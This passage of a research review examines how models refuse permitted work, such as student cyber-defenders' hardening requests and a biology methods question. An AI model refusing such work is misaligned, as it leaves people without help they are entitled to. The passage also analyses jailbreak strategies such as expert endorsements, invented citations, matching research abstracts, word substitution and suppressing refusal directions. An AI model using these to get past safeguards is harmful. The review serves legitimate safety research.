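Because the technical rewritings change vocabulary and register together, the study cannot separate those effects. Some rewritings may also change the request slightly, since putting a plain request for instructions into academic language can easily turn it into a request for an explanation, which is usually less harmful. Technical rewriting has a modest effect compared with some of the other rewritings, such as adding a claim that an expert endorsed the request, which raised compliance by 16 to 61 points, depending on the model. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

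Other evidence often cited for the power of technical language lacks a plain-language version of the prompts for comparison. In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) wrote 400 design tasks that hide a dangerous purpose among engineering or scientific specifications, and 100 harmless prompts. They tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o, used as the judge, graded 94.25% of the results on the harmful tasks as full compliance.

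This figure measures how often small models carry out such tasks. The technical wording may have had little effect, since the models might have complied with plain versions too. An earlier release of Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the plain requests in SORRY-Bench. Comparing the harmful tasks with the harmless prompts does not isolate the effect of the wording, because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the harmless prompts are simpler than the harmful tasks, which are often highly technical. Some of the sample tasks could also come from an engineer with a legitimate project, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse them.

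The judge, GPT-4o, may also be unreliable. The scale had four levels, from full rejection to full obedience, but GPT-4o used only the top and bottom ones for the harmful tasks. The compliance patterns of the three models were also identical, which would be rare for different models, so GPT-4o may have graded the tasks more than the replies. It had trouble with harmless prompts too, giving a short story about a friendly robot and a gardener 5 out of 20 for safety precautions.

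### Appeals to scientific authority

Scientific language can also work as an appeal to authority. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) tested this with social science research. Some published papers discuss benefits of stereotypes, such as faster information processing. Ge and colleagues gave models a one-sided summary that misused such papers as evidence that harmful stereotypes are good, and asked the models to continue a neutral conversation in a biased way. GPT-4 rated the bias in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). Its ratings of 100 replies agreed well with human ratings (kappa = 0.88).

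When the researchers asked GPT-4o for biased replies without the summary, it scored 0. With the summary, it scored 1.71, between slight and mild bias on their scale. Scores for the other models ranged from 1.09 for GPT-4 to 3.26 for Gemini. The message with the summary also gave the model a persona sympathetic to stereotypes, so two things changed at once. However, GPT-4o scored 0 in a separate test that used only role-play.

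Ge and colleagues then replaced the real papers with invented ones attributed to notable researchers and leading journals or conferences. They report that GPT-4o's score rose to 2.56, but this figure is probably too high. The overall score should be close to 2.25, the average of their separate scores for gender, race, religion and profession, which range from 2.12 to 2.37. The invented papers also raised the score of Cohere's Command R+ but lowered the scores of four other models. They therefore worked about as well as real papers in several models, but not reliably better.

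The method failed on Claude and on OpenAI's o1 because neither model would summarise the papers in the way the researchers asked. A refusal early in the process can therefore stop the whole attack, but this result doesn't show how either model would have responded to a finished summary.

This experiment provides little evidence about rare words, because the researchers openly asked for harmful bias every time, without removing any sensitive words from the request. When they removed the authors' names or the places of publication from the summary, GPT-4o's replies became less biased. When they simplified the summary for schoolchildren, the replies became slightly more biased. None of these changes made much difference on GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o results suggest that the appearance of authority increased bias and that a scientific style, if anything, slightly reduced it. However, even the simplified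 summary still described scientific research, so the model had other signs that the material was academic.

Ge and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective, an automated tool that scores rude or insulting language from 0 to 1. With the genuine papers, average scores stayed between 0.067 and 0.175. Responses with such low scores can still be strongly biased, since a stereotype can be expressed politely. When the researchers made toxicity the goal and invented papers about its benefits, GPT-4o scored 0.58, but GPT-4 scored only 0.04. Perspective is a poor tool for detecting jailbreaks in general. When Xie and colleagues compared possible judges, its agreement with human labels of compliance had a kappa of 0.01, barely better than chance.

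Claims of authority can also have the opposite effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small open models that an organisation could run on its own computers, and found that they refused more often when a prompt opened with a claim that it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. To check whether the length or formality of this opening might be the cause, the researchers tested paraphrases of the same length and style on 200 prompts from the category that drew the most refusals. A Llama model refused 11 prompts with one version of the lawyer's opening and 12 with the other. Apertus, another open model, refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase.

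In both models, refusals stayed well above the rate without any opening, so the claim of authority probably caused much of the increase. But the gap between 34 and 57 is large for two openings that make the same claim. An experiment's result can depend heavily on one choice of phrase, and testing only one version of the opening would not have revealed this.

### Matching and non-matching fields

If models associate technical language with legitimate work, its effect should be greatest when the language comes from the same field as the request. The best test of this prediction so far is *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), in which Hung, Yang and colleagues chose eight harmful requests on different subjects and found a research paper from a related field for each. They paired every request with every paper, which gave 8 matching pairs and 56 non-matching ones, and put the paper's abstract into the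 conversation before the request.

DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, scored the replies. A score of 0.2 or less meant a refusal, and 0.8 or more meant full compliance. Hung and colleagues ran each combination three times and published the average for each pair. The averages below are calculated from those published scores.

| Model | Matching paper | Non-matching paper |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.50 |
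| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Scores are 0.25 to 0.32 higher on average when the paper matches the request. Each request and each paper appears in one matching pair and seven non-matching ones, so the difference can't come from some requests being easier to get answered or some papers being more persuasive overall. The pattern doesn't hold for every pair, since a request for conspiracy material scored 0.14 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its matching paper, well below that model's average for non-matching pairs.

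This fits the idea that field context makes a request look like legitimate work, but the gap could have other causes. A chemistry question is an odd change of subject after an abstract on financial fraud, and that might make a model more cautious. A paper from the same field as the question might also contain facts that help the model write a more detailed answer. The judge would then give a higher harm score even if the model was no more likely to answer.

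The comparison is also small, with one paper for each of eight subjects. It doesn't test the requests without a paper, so it cannot show whether adding a non-matching paper makes a model more or less likely to comply. The researchers did not vary the vocabulary of the request separately from its surroundings, so their result concerns field context. A technical term in an otherwise plain message may have a much smaller effect.

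Hung and colleagues left the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models out of this comparison because classifiers check these models' input first. Some specialist papers, including literature on making viruses, triggered the classifiers, and the researchers got back an empty reply. Technical language can therefore also cause a block. A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of virology may flag it as dangerous, even though the model behind it may interpret the same words as a sign that a scientist is asking. This leads to over-refusal for working virologists.

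### What counts as a refusal

Refusal counts are also harder to interpret when a system has several safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates blocks by the provider's classifier, refusals written by the model, and blocks by a filter on the finished reply. On a set of 97 harmful prompts, the provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of those sent to Claude Opus 5. If a technical rewording got more of these prompts answered, the total would not show whether the classifier had missed the term or the model had stopped refusing. In Hung and colleagues' case, the classifiers would have completely hidden the model's behaviour.

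The choice of requests limits what an experiment can find. The same study reports that current models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound unsafe. Better wording can hardly lower rates this close to zero. A model may also refuse some harmful requests so firmly that a small change of wording has no visible effect. From a pool of 7,664 prompts, the researchers ended up with only 9 to 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A single word is most likely to matter in these borderline prompts, so an experiment that used only them would find a larger effect than one that used typical requests, even if both were done well.

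Researchers also disagree about how to count a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the requested information. Xie and colleagues count it as compliance because it contains the information. Zhang and colleagues count it as a refusal because they look for a sentence in which the model declines. If technical wording made a model more likely to apologise and then answer, only Xie and colleagues' method would show an effect.

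The count can also be distorted in the other direction when a model misunderstands a request. In SORRY-Bench, a reply that gives no real help counts as a refusal, whatever the reason. A model that doesn't know a technical term may answer a different question, and the judge will then record a refusal even though no safeguard intervened. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which applied all 20 of the SORRY-Bench rewritings to 17 newer systems, describes a similar problem with coded messages. If a model replies in plain text instead of the expected cipher, decoding turns the reply into nonsense, and the judge scores it as not complying. The rarest technical terms may therefore be better at getting past safeguards than the count suggests, although the user still gets no useful answer in these cases.

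Finally, the two wordings may not mean the same thing. In 57 harmless prompts that models tended to refuse, Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a phrase, such as one about not getting caught, rather than a single word. Deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. They report these results separately because the deletion changes the request. If a study asks a language model to rewrite hundreds of requests in technical terms, the model could remove similar phrases without anyone noticing, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effect to the technical terms.

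### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies how rare a word is while holding its meaning, the register and the length of the request constant. They therefore cannot show whether a technical term gets through because the checker doesn't recognize it or because of something else about the wording. Rare words and technical words only partly overlap. "Gloaming", meaning dusk, is rare but not technical, and most adults know the technical term "hypertension".

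The comparison of rewordings described earlier could separate the effect of a word's rarity from that of its register by testing four versions of a request: one with a common everyday word, one with a rare everyday word, one with a common technical term and one with a rare technical term. The rest of the request would stay the same, and human readers would confirm that all four versions had the same meaning. If both rare versions got through more often than both common ones, the likely reason would be that the checker did not recognize the rare words, whether everyday or technical.

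Zhang and colleagues come closest to this design by replacing single words. They also tested harmful prompts, where replacing the most sensitive word lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points across the eight models, though the replies became only slightly more harmful. A synonym picked at random from the suitable candidates lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing one based on their measurements added only another 2 to 8. Most of the reduction came from removing the sensitive word, regardless of which synonym replaced it. This supports the surface-cue explanation, at least for open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

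But Zhang and colleagues chose synonyms for their meaning and lack of harmful associations, not for how common they were. Some may have been rarer than the words they replaced, which could explain part of the effect. No human checked that the meanings matched, though the researchers list this as future work.

Experiments can control for how rare words are, as *FreqBLiMP* (2026) does in a test of grammar that uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers built versions of these pairs with words of different frequencies and measured the probability that language models assigned to the grammatical sentences. In every model they tested, this probability fell steadily as the words became rarer. They did not have word counts from each model's training data, so they took the frequencies from a general collection of text. A study of refusals could do the same, even for commercial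 models whose training data is secret.

No study from 2026 seems to combine this control with a count of refusals. One obstacle is finding suitable words. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried to reword, no synonym without a harmful association existed, and another 11% of the rewordings failed their other checks. Finding four words for the same thing, with the right mix of rarity and register, would be even harder. Using harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse would give researchers more choice and carry less risk, but a word that prevents a mistaken refusal might not get a harmful request past the same model.

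## Measurements inside models: how refusal is represented

A refusal count can't show why a model answered a request containing a technical term. The model may have failed to interpret the term, or it may have interpreted it correctly and still not refused. Researchers can look for the difference in the activations the model computes as it processes the request. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of commercial models, so most of this research uses open models, which anyone can download and run.

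### Recording and comparing activations

A model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates a token's list using the tokens before it. The last token's list can therefore carry information about the whole text, and researchers usually record that one.

They first run the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and average the lists in each group to find its centre. They then record the list for a new request and check which centre it is closer to. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two lists as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the similarity to the answered centre from the similarity to the refused centre gives a score, which is positive if the new request is more like the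 refused ones.

Suppose the ski resort has trained its model to decline climate questions, and suppose that each activation has only two numbers. The refused centre is (0, 1) and the answered centre is (1, 0). A question about radiative forcing produces (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity is 0.6 to the refused centre and 0.8 to the answered one. The score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which places the question with the ones the model answers. The score doesn't show whether the model failed to connect radiative forcing with the climate or made the connection and was going to answer anyway.

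The choice of requests also affects the centres. Many studies take harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful ones from collections written to test safeguards. The two kinds differ in phrasing as well as harmfulness, and the averages reflect both differences. This may be why Wang and colleagues' classifiers, trained on activations, recognised so few harmful requests from unfamiliar collections. With Gemma and Llama, classifiers trained on the larger model's activations recognised fewer of these requests than those trained on the smaller model's.

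### Between the harmless and harmful groups

Hung and colleagues found that models complied more when a research paper matched the request. They also examined activations in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this time using conversations about AI safety research instead of papers from eight fields. The early messages discussed the research harmlessly, and later ones introduced a harmful request worded to fit the discussion. The researchers recorded activations at the model's 24th layer and plotted them in two dimensions alongside those from ordinary harmless and harmful requests. The early messages fell among the harmless requests, and the later ones fell between the two groups, in an area they call the "gray zone".

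The map was made with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The paper describes the positions in words and does not give a distance from either group. A flat map of such long lists can mislead, because a point can appear to lie between two groups when it is actually far from both.

The map also does not establish that position predicts refusal. Its colours show how harmful the replies were. The requests with the most harmful replies lay close to the refusal region, and those with milder replies lay further away. If closeness to that region reliably led to refusal, the pattern should be the reverse. Hung and colleagues suggest that the successful requests were close enough to harmful content to get a substantial answer but not close enough to trigger a refusal. The requests nearest the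 harmful group may also have asked for harmful content more directly, so any answer contained more of it. To test whether position predicts refusal, researchers would have to set a cut-off in advance and check it against the model's responses to new requests.

Hung and colleagues measured attention weights in the same model. These weights control how much the model draws on each earlier token. They tested 20 harmful requests in three conditions: alone, unchanged after an academic discussion, and reworded to fit the discussion that preceded them. The sensitive words received strong attention in the first two conditions and substantially less in the third. This suggests that the wording of the request mattered more than its surroundings, which fits the surface-cue explanation. However, a low attention weight doesn't prove that a model ignored a word, and the rewording may have changed what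 the request asked for.

Hung and colleagues took their mapping method from *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which showed how much such maps depend on the number of prompts. On a map with 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and most jailbreaks appeared on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, no straight line separated the groups, and about half the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts.

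Gao and colleagues' full analysis covered 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Jailbreaks fell mostly in regions of their own, outside the harmful group, rather than between the harmful and harmless groups. The two studies used different models and attacks, so both descriptions could be accurate, but jailbreaks may not generally fall between the two groups.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the position of activations affects the model's behaviour by shifting the activations of harmful requests in random directions. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. It resisted fewer as the shift grew, with a sharp drop over a certain range of distances. Since the requests themselves stayed the same, this is evidence that changing the activations caused the change in behaviour. But a large random shift could disrupt much else in the model besides its safeguards.

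### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already found a more specific cause. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. They did this at many points in the model and kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusal.

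Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Suppressing it made them answer many harmful instructions that they would otherwise have refused. Because the effect worked both ways, the direction evidently helps cause refusal and is not just a by-product of it.

Later studies found that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, but the study also found a shared core. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin,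 2026) tested 24 open models and found that refusal is partly specific to a field. Technical language from one field could therefore weaken refusal more in that field than in others, but a direct test would have to vary the language.

Arditi and colleagues' method also leaves it unclear what the direction represents. The models refused most of the harmful instructions, so the difference between the averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. In the yoga example, Gemma 7B's refusal described yoga as potentially harmful. Adding the direction may have changed how the model assessed yoga, or it may only have made the model produce a typical refusal, including a typical reason.

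### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a way to distinguish how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's text to mark where it ends and where the reply should begin. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last of these added tokens.

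They calculated the centres from harmful requests that the models refused and harmless ones that the models answered. They then examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused. The table shows which centre these requests were closer to on average.

| Request | At the end of the user's text | At the end of the whole prompt |
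|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The activations at the end of the user's text mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. The pattern was clearest in Llama 3 and Qwen2. In Llama 2, a strong refusal signal appeared only in the later layers.

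Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for harmfulness from the first position and one for refusal from the second. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

The researchers separated the two effects by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights", is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made models switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made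 the model more likely to respond negatively.

This separation matters for technical vocabulary because a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Training it on more specialist terms would then do little good, because the failure occurs after the model has interpreted the term, between the harm assessment and the refusal. If the harmfulness score is also low, the model may not have learned the term, or it may have learned it but classify the request as legitimate.

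Zhao and colleagues found both patterns. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the models answered, the internal score still classed 94% as harmful in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. For successful jailbreaks that rephrased the request persuasively, the figures were 42%, 65% and 75%. These jailbreaks are the closest in the study to requests in technical prose, because they also change the wording of the request itself. In the remaining 25% to 58%, depending on the model, the rewording had evidently changed how the model represented the request as well as whether it refused. These percentages depend on a cut-off score of zero, which the researchers acknowledge may not be the best one.

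Their results also suggest another reading of the gray zone. Zhao and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests at the end of the prompt because the model will answer both. Gao and colleagues' method uses the last token of the input. If Hung and colleagues recorded the same position, their map may partly show how likely the model was to answer, rather than how strongly it represented the request as harmful.

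Three studies from 2026 found a similar separation in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, with the two directions diverging most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a reply at once instead of writing it token by token. Its classifier scores the activations for the reply from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.0079 for harmless requests that it refused, so the classifier was mostly not detecting refusal. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, and the researchers say that refusal may contribute to some scores.

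In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a small Qwen model almost entirely stopped refusing under an attack that controls the start of its reply. Its internal harm score averaged about 0.97 for harmful requests, whether it refused or answered them, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. However, this attack doesn't reword the request, so the harm score was unlikely to change much.

The same study found that wording does affect the harm score. The score flagged 97% of harmful requests phrased like those used to calibrate it, but only 49% of unsafe requests phrased differently. When the researchers trained it on a wider mixture of requests, it caught more unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 64% of harmless requests that sound unsafe, up from 12%. A technical request could therefore get a low score even if the model had represented the harm.

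Zhao and colleagues' score was less affected by misleading words. It classed as harmless 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, many of them because of alarming words. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on similar questions. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues mainly used the last token in the last layer, while Zhao and colleagues used the end of the user's text and averaged across layers. The tests also used different models and selections of questions.

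### Fixed refusals as a special case

The link between assessment and refusal may be weak partly because of how developers train models to refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode", a narrow pattern of response with little connection to the rest of the model's language. They collected replies from two open models to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3's replies to harmful instructions began with the same words.

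The researchers then trained a model to give one of three kinds of reply to harmful requests: a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for the particular request. The model learned the two fixed replies almost equally fast, and after about 100 training steps it reproduced them nearly perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen in training. Learning a fixed refusal was thus much like learning to repeat an arbitrary sentence. The tailored replies never matched the example replies as closely, partly because a good tailored reply doesn't have to match the example word for word.

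A second test measured the gradient, the adjustment that training would make to the model in response to an example. The researchers paired the same four harmful requests with each kind of reply and recorded the gradient's size and its cosine similarity to the gradient for the fixed refusal.

| Reply used in training | Size of gradient | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 1.00 |
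| Arbitrary fixed text | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the request | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal and the arbitrary text produced gradients of about the same size, and the tailored reply produced gradients about an eighth as large. The sample was small, at four requests, and the replies differed in length as well as in how closely they fitted the request. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients cannot show which difference was responsible.

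They also tested whether refusals survived further training on harmless material. They first trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, with different kinds of reply to the harmful ones, and then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows what share of the replies to harmful test requests a judge rated as harmful.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Tailored replies, before | Tailored replies, after |
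|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Models trained with tailored replies were safer both before and after further training, although that training made all the models much less safe. In Qwen2.5, the share of harmful responses rose by about 30 points with tailored replies and 26 with fixed ones. In Mistral, it rose by about 60 and 63 points. The advantage after further training in these two models therefore came mostly from being safer beforehand. Only Llama 3 clearly lost less safety with tailored replies. When the later training consisted of maths problems, its refusal rate also fell less, from 68% to 34% with tailored replies and from 61% to 16% with fixed refusals.

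Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues did not vary the wording of requests, so applying their findings to technical vocabulary is an extrapolation. When they tested Llama 3 on XSTest, which includes both harmless and unsafe questions, it made almost no difference whether the model had been trained with fixed refusals or tailored replies. With fixed refusals, it refused 9.2% of the harmless questions and 76% of the unsafe ones. With tailored replies, it refused 9.6% and 75.5%. Tailored replies might have been expected to improve the model's judgment, because a fixed refusal is the same for every harmful request and a model could learn it from a crude signal such as blunt wording. The style of refusal seems to affect what a model does after further training more than how it distinguishes between requests.

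### Technical terms and the four explanations

Of the four explanations, these measurements support surface cues the most. Attention to sensitive words fell when Hung and colleagues reworded the request, and the harm score in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* detected only half of the unsafe requests with unfamiliar phrasing. This support is indirect because neither study isolated technical terms. Ignorance of a term cannot have been the main reason in cases where Zhao and colleagues' models registered harm and answered anyway. Persuasive rewordings lowered the harm score, which is also consistent with models associating certain kinds of prose with legitimate work. The fourth explanation, that a request's acceptability depends on who sends it, remains untested because none of these experiments varied the sender while keeping the text the same.

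Experiments that change activations directly show that particular directions can control refusal, but not that a technical term gets a request answered by changing activations along those directions. The models tested were open and mostly small, with about eight billion parameters, and large commercial models may represent harm differently. Measurements inside a language model also cannot explain why a separate classifier or word list in front of it let a request through.

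A more direct experiment would record the harmfulness and refusal scores for a plain request and a technical version with the same meaning, and separately prompt the model to define the technical term. If the definition was correct and the technical version kept a high harmfulness score but had a lower refusal score, the problem would lie in the step from assessing harm to refusing. If both scores fell despite a correct definition, the likely causes would be surface cues or an association with legitimate work. A wrong definition and two low scores would suggest the model had not learned the term.

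## Records of real use: blocked defenders and ordinary jailbreaks

Researchers wrote or collected most of the requests in the experiments above to test safeguards. Records of real use contain requests people made for other reasons, such as to get help with a network under attack. These records can show whether technical wording matters outside the laboratory, but they rarely include the same request worded in two ways. If a model refuses one person's technical question and answers another person's plain one, the two questions may differ in much more than vocabulary.

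### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

People who defend computer networks use many of the same terms as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this leads models to refuse defenders. It analyses 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation has one prompt and one reply, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The students had permission to do this work, so the researchers treat every refusal as a mistake.

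The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether they contained any of 11 security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and by whether they contained phrases that suggest authorisation, such as "blue team", the name for the defending side in a security exercise. The prompt counts in this table are estimates calculated from the published percentages.

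| Prompts | Refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| With a security term | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without a security term | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With an authorisation phrase | 21.8% | 130 |
| Without an authorisation phrase | 11.6% | 2,260 |
| With a security term and an authorisation phrase | 50.0% | 10 |
| With a security term only | 28.7% | 110 |

The models refused prompts with a security term 2.72 times as often as prompts without one. But in SORRY-Bench, technical terms made models more likely to comply. The surface-cue explanation can explain both results. The technical terms in SORRY-Bench replaced blunt words. In computer security, "exploit" and "payload" are the blunt words, and they probably appeared in many of the requests that developers trained these models to refuse.

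Models refused requests more often when the user claimed authorisation, much as the small open models described earlier did when the user claimed to be a lawyer. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both features is high, but it is based on about five refusals.

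### How comparable the prompts were

Campbell and colleagues divided the whole collection of prompts by whether each contained a listed security term. They describe the two groups as "semantically equivalent" but did not match prompts by meaning, so a question about how an exploit works may be compared with one about searching a log file. The models refused 34.3% of the prompts about malware and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none of those about log analysis. Comparing prompts within each kind of task would have been fairer, but even that would be difficult here because the researchers assigned tasks by keyword too. The word "exploit" both counts as a security term and can place a prompt under vulnerability assessment.

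Models refused requests for system hardening most often, at a rate of 43.8%. Hardening means making a system's settings more secure, and few tasks are more plainly defensive, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models refuse defenders because their requests resemble attacks. The paper does not give the number of prompts for each task, and a rate of 43.8% could come from as few as 16 prompts.

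The word lists also produce false matches. A system administrator may "dump" a database or open a "shell" for routine work. The authorisation phrases include "our network", "our system" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, could count as a statement of authorisation. The higher refusal rate for prompts containing these phrases is therefore weaker evidence about explicit claims of permission than it first appears.

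The method for detecting refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched the replies for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". But a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well call it "potentially malicious", and good advice on hardening might warn that an insecure setting "could be used for" an attack. Such phrases are more likely in replies about attacks, so the program may have exaggerated the difference in refusals between prompts with and without security terms.

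Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program counted 50% of them as refusals, a majority of the researchers counted 35%, and the two counts agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that about 65 of the 100 replies the program flagged were real refusals, and that it missed about five among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't necessarily follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of replies in the full collection, so the sample evidently contained a much larger share of flagged replies. If the sample's error rates hold for the full collection, about 5% of the 2,099 unflagged replies were refusals, and the program missed about as many refusals as it wrongly counted.

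The researchers also tested the effect of authorisation more directly by having a language model remove those phrases while keeping the security terms. The refusal rate on these tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of roughly ten refusals. However, they describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused. If they retested only those prompts, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Retesting the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how often this happens.

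The one published example of this rewriting also slightly changes the purpose of the request. The student originally wanted a password-testing tool to train people for a competition, and the new version asks for one to improve "our skills". Campbell and colleagues present the test as evidence that security terms cause refusals, but the test kept those terms, and they report no test that removed them.

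It's also unclear how much the refusals affected the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They expect refusals to hinder autonomous security agents more, because an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request as a person would.

### Why keywords predicted so few refusals

Another part of the study seems to contradict its main result. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused, giving each one different information. They measured the predictions with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

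| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt embedding and all annotations | 0.842 |
| Prompt embedding only | 0.827 |
| All annotations | 0.669 |
| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Security terms and authorisation phrases | 0.572 |
| Kind of task | 0.569 |

Security terms and authorisation phrases each went with much higher refusal rates, but together they barely helped predict refusals because the terms were rare. Only about 5% of prompts contained one, and nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts without any. By the estimates above, about 12.6% of refused prompts and 4.0% of answered prompts contained a security term. A classifier based only on whether a prompt contained a security term would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.126 − 0.040) / 2, or about 0.54. Even if the models had refused every prompt with a listed term and treated the others as before, the AUC would have been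 only about 0.66.

The low figure shows that these 11 words cannot explain most of the refusals, so a simple keyword account based on them fails. The words may still have had some effect, and models could also have reacted to words that are not on the list, such as "malware".

Because embeddings gave a much better result, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how close a prompt's meaning is to harmful content. They may be right, but embeddings also reflect vocabulary, style and subject. In Wang and colleagues' tests on familiar kinds of text, simple word counts did nearly as well as richer representations. A similar classifier that counted every word in the students' prompts would help to show whether embeddings captured more than vocabulary.

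Near-duplicates could also have raised the score. Students working on the same problem may have sent almost the same prompt several times, or the researchers may have included one prompt with replies from different models. The classifier could then have seen a close copy of a test prompt during training. The researchers also looked at each prompt's ten nearest neighbours, the prompts with the most similar embeddings. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of refused prompts, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered prompts. Prompts similar to a refused one were therefore refused more often, but the models still answered about two thirds of them.

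### Biologists and broad classifiers

Biologists have had similar trouble with newer systems. Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. The article doesn't give the wording of the researchers' requests.

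bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, gives more detail. They asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, a step in studying the DNA of the sample's microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open models answered, and Quick, who knows the technique well, graded their answers between 60% and 85%.

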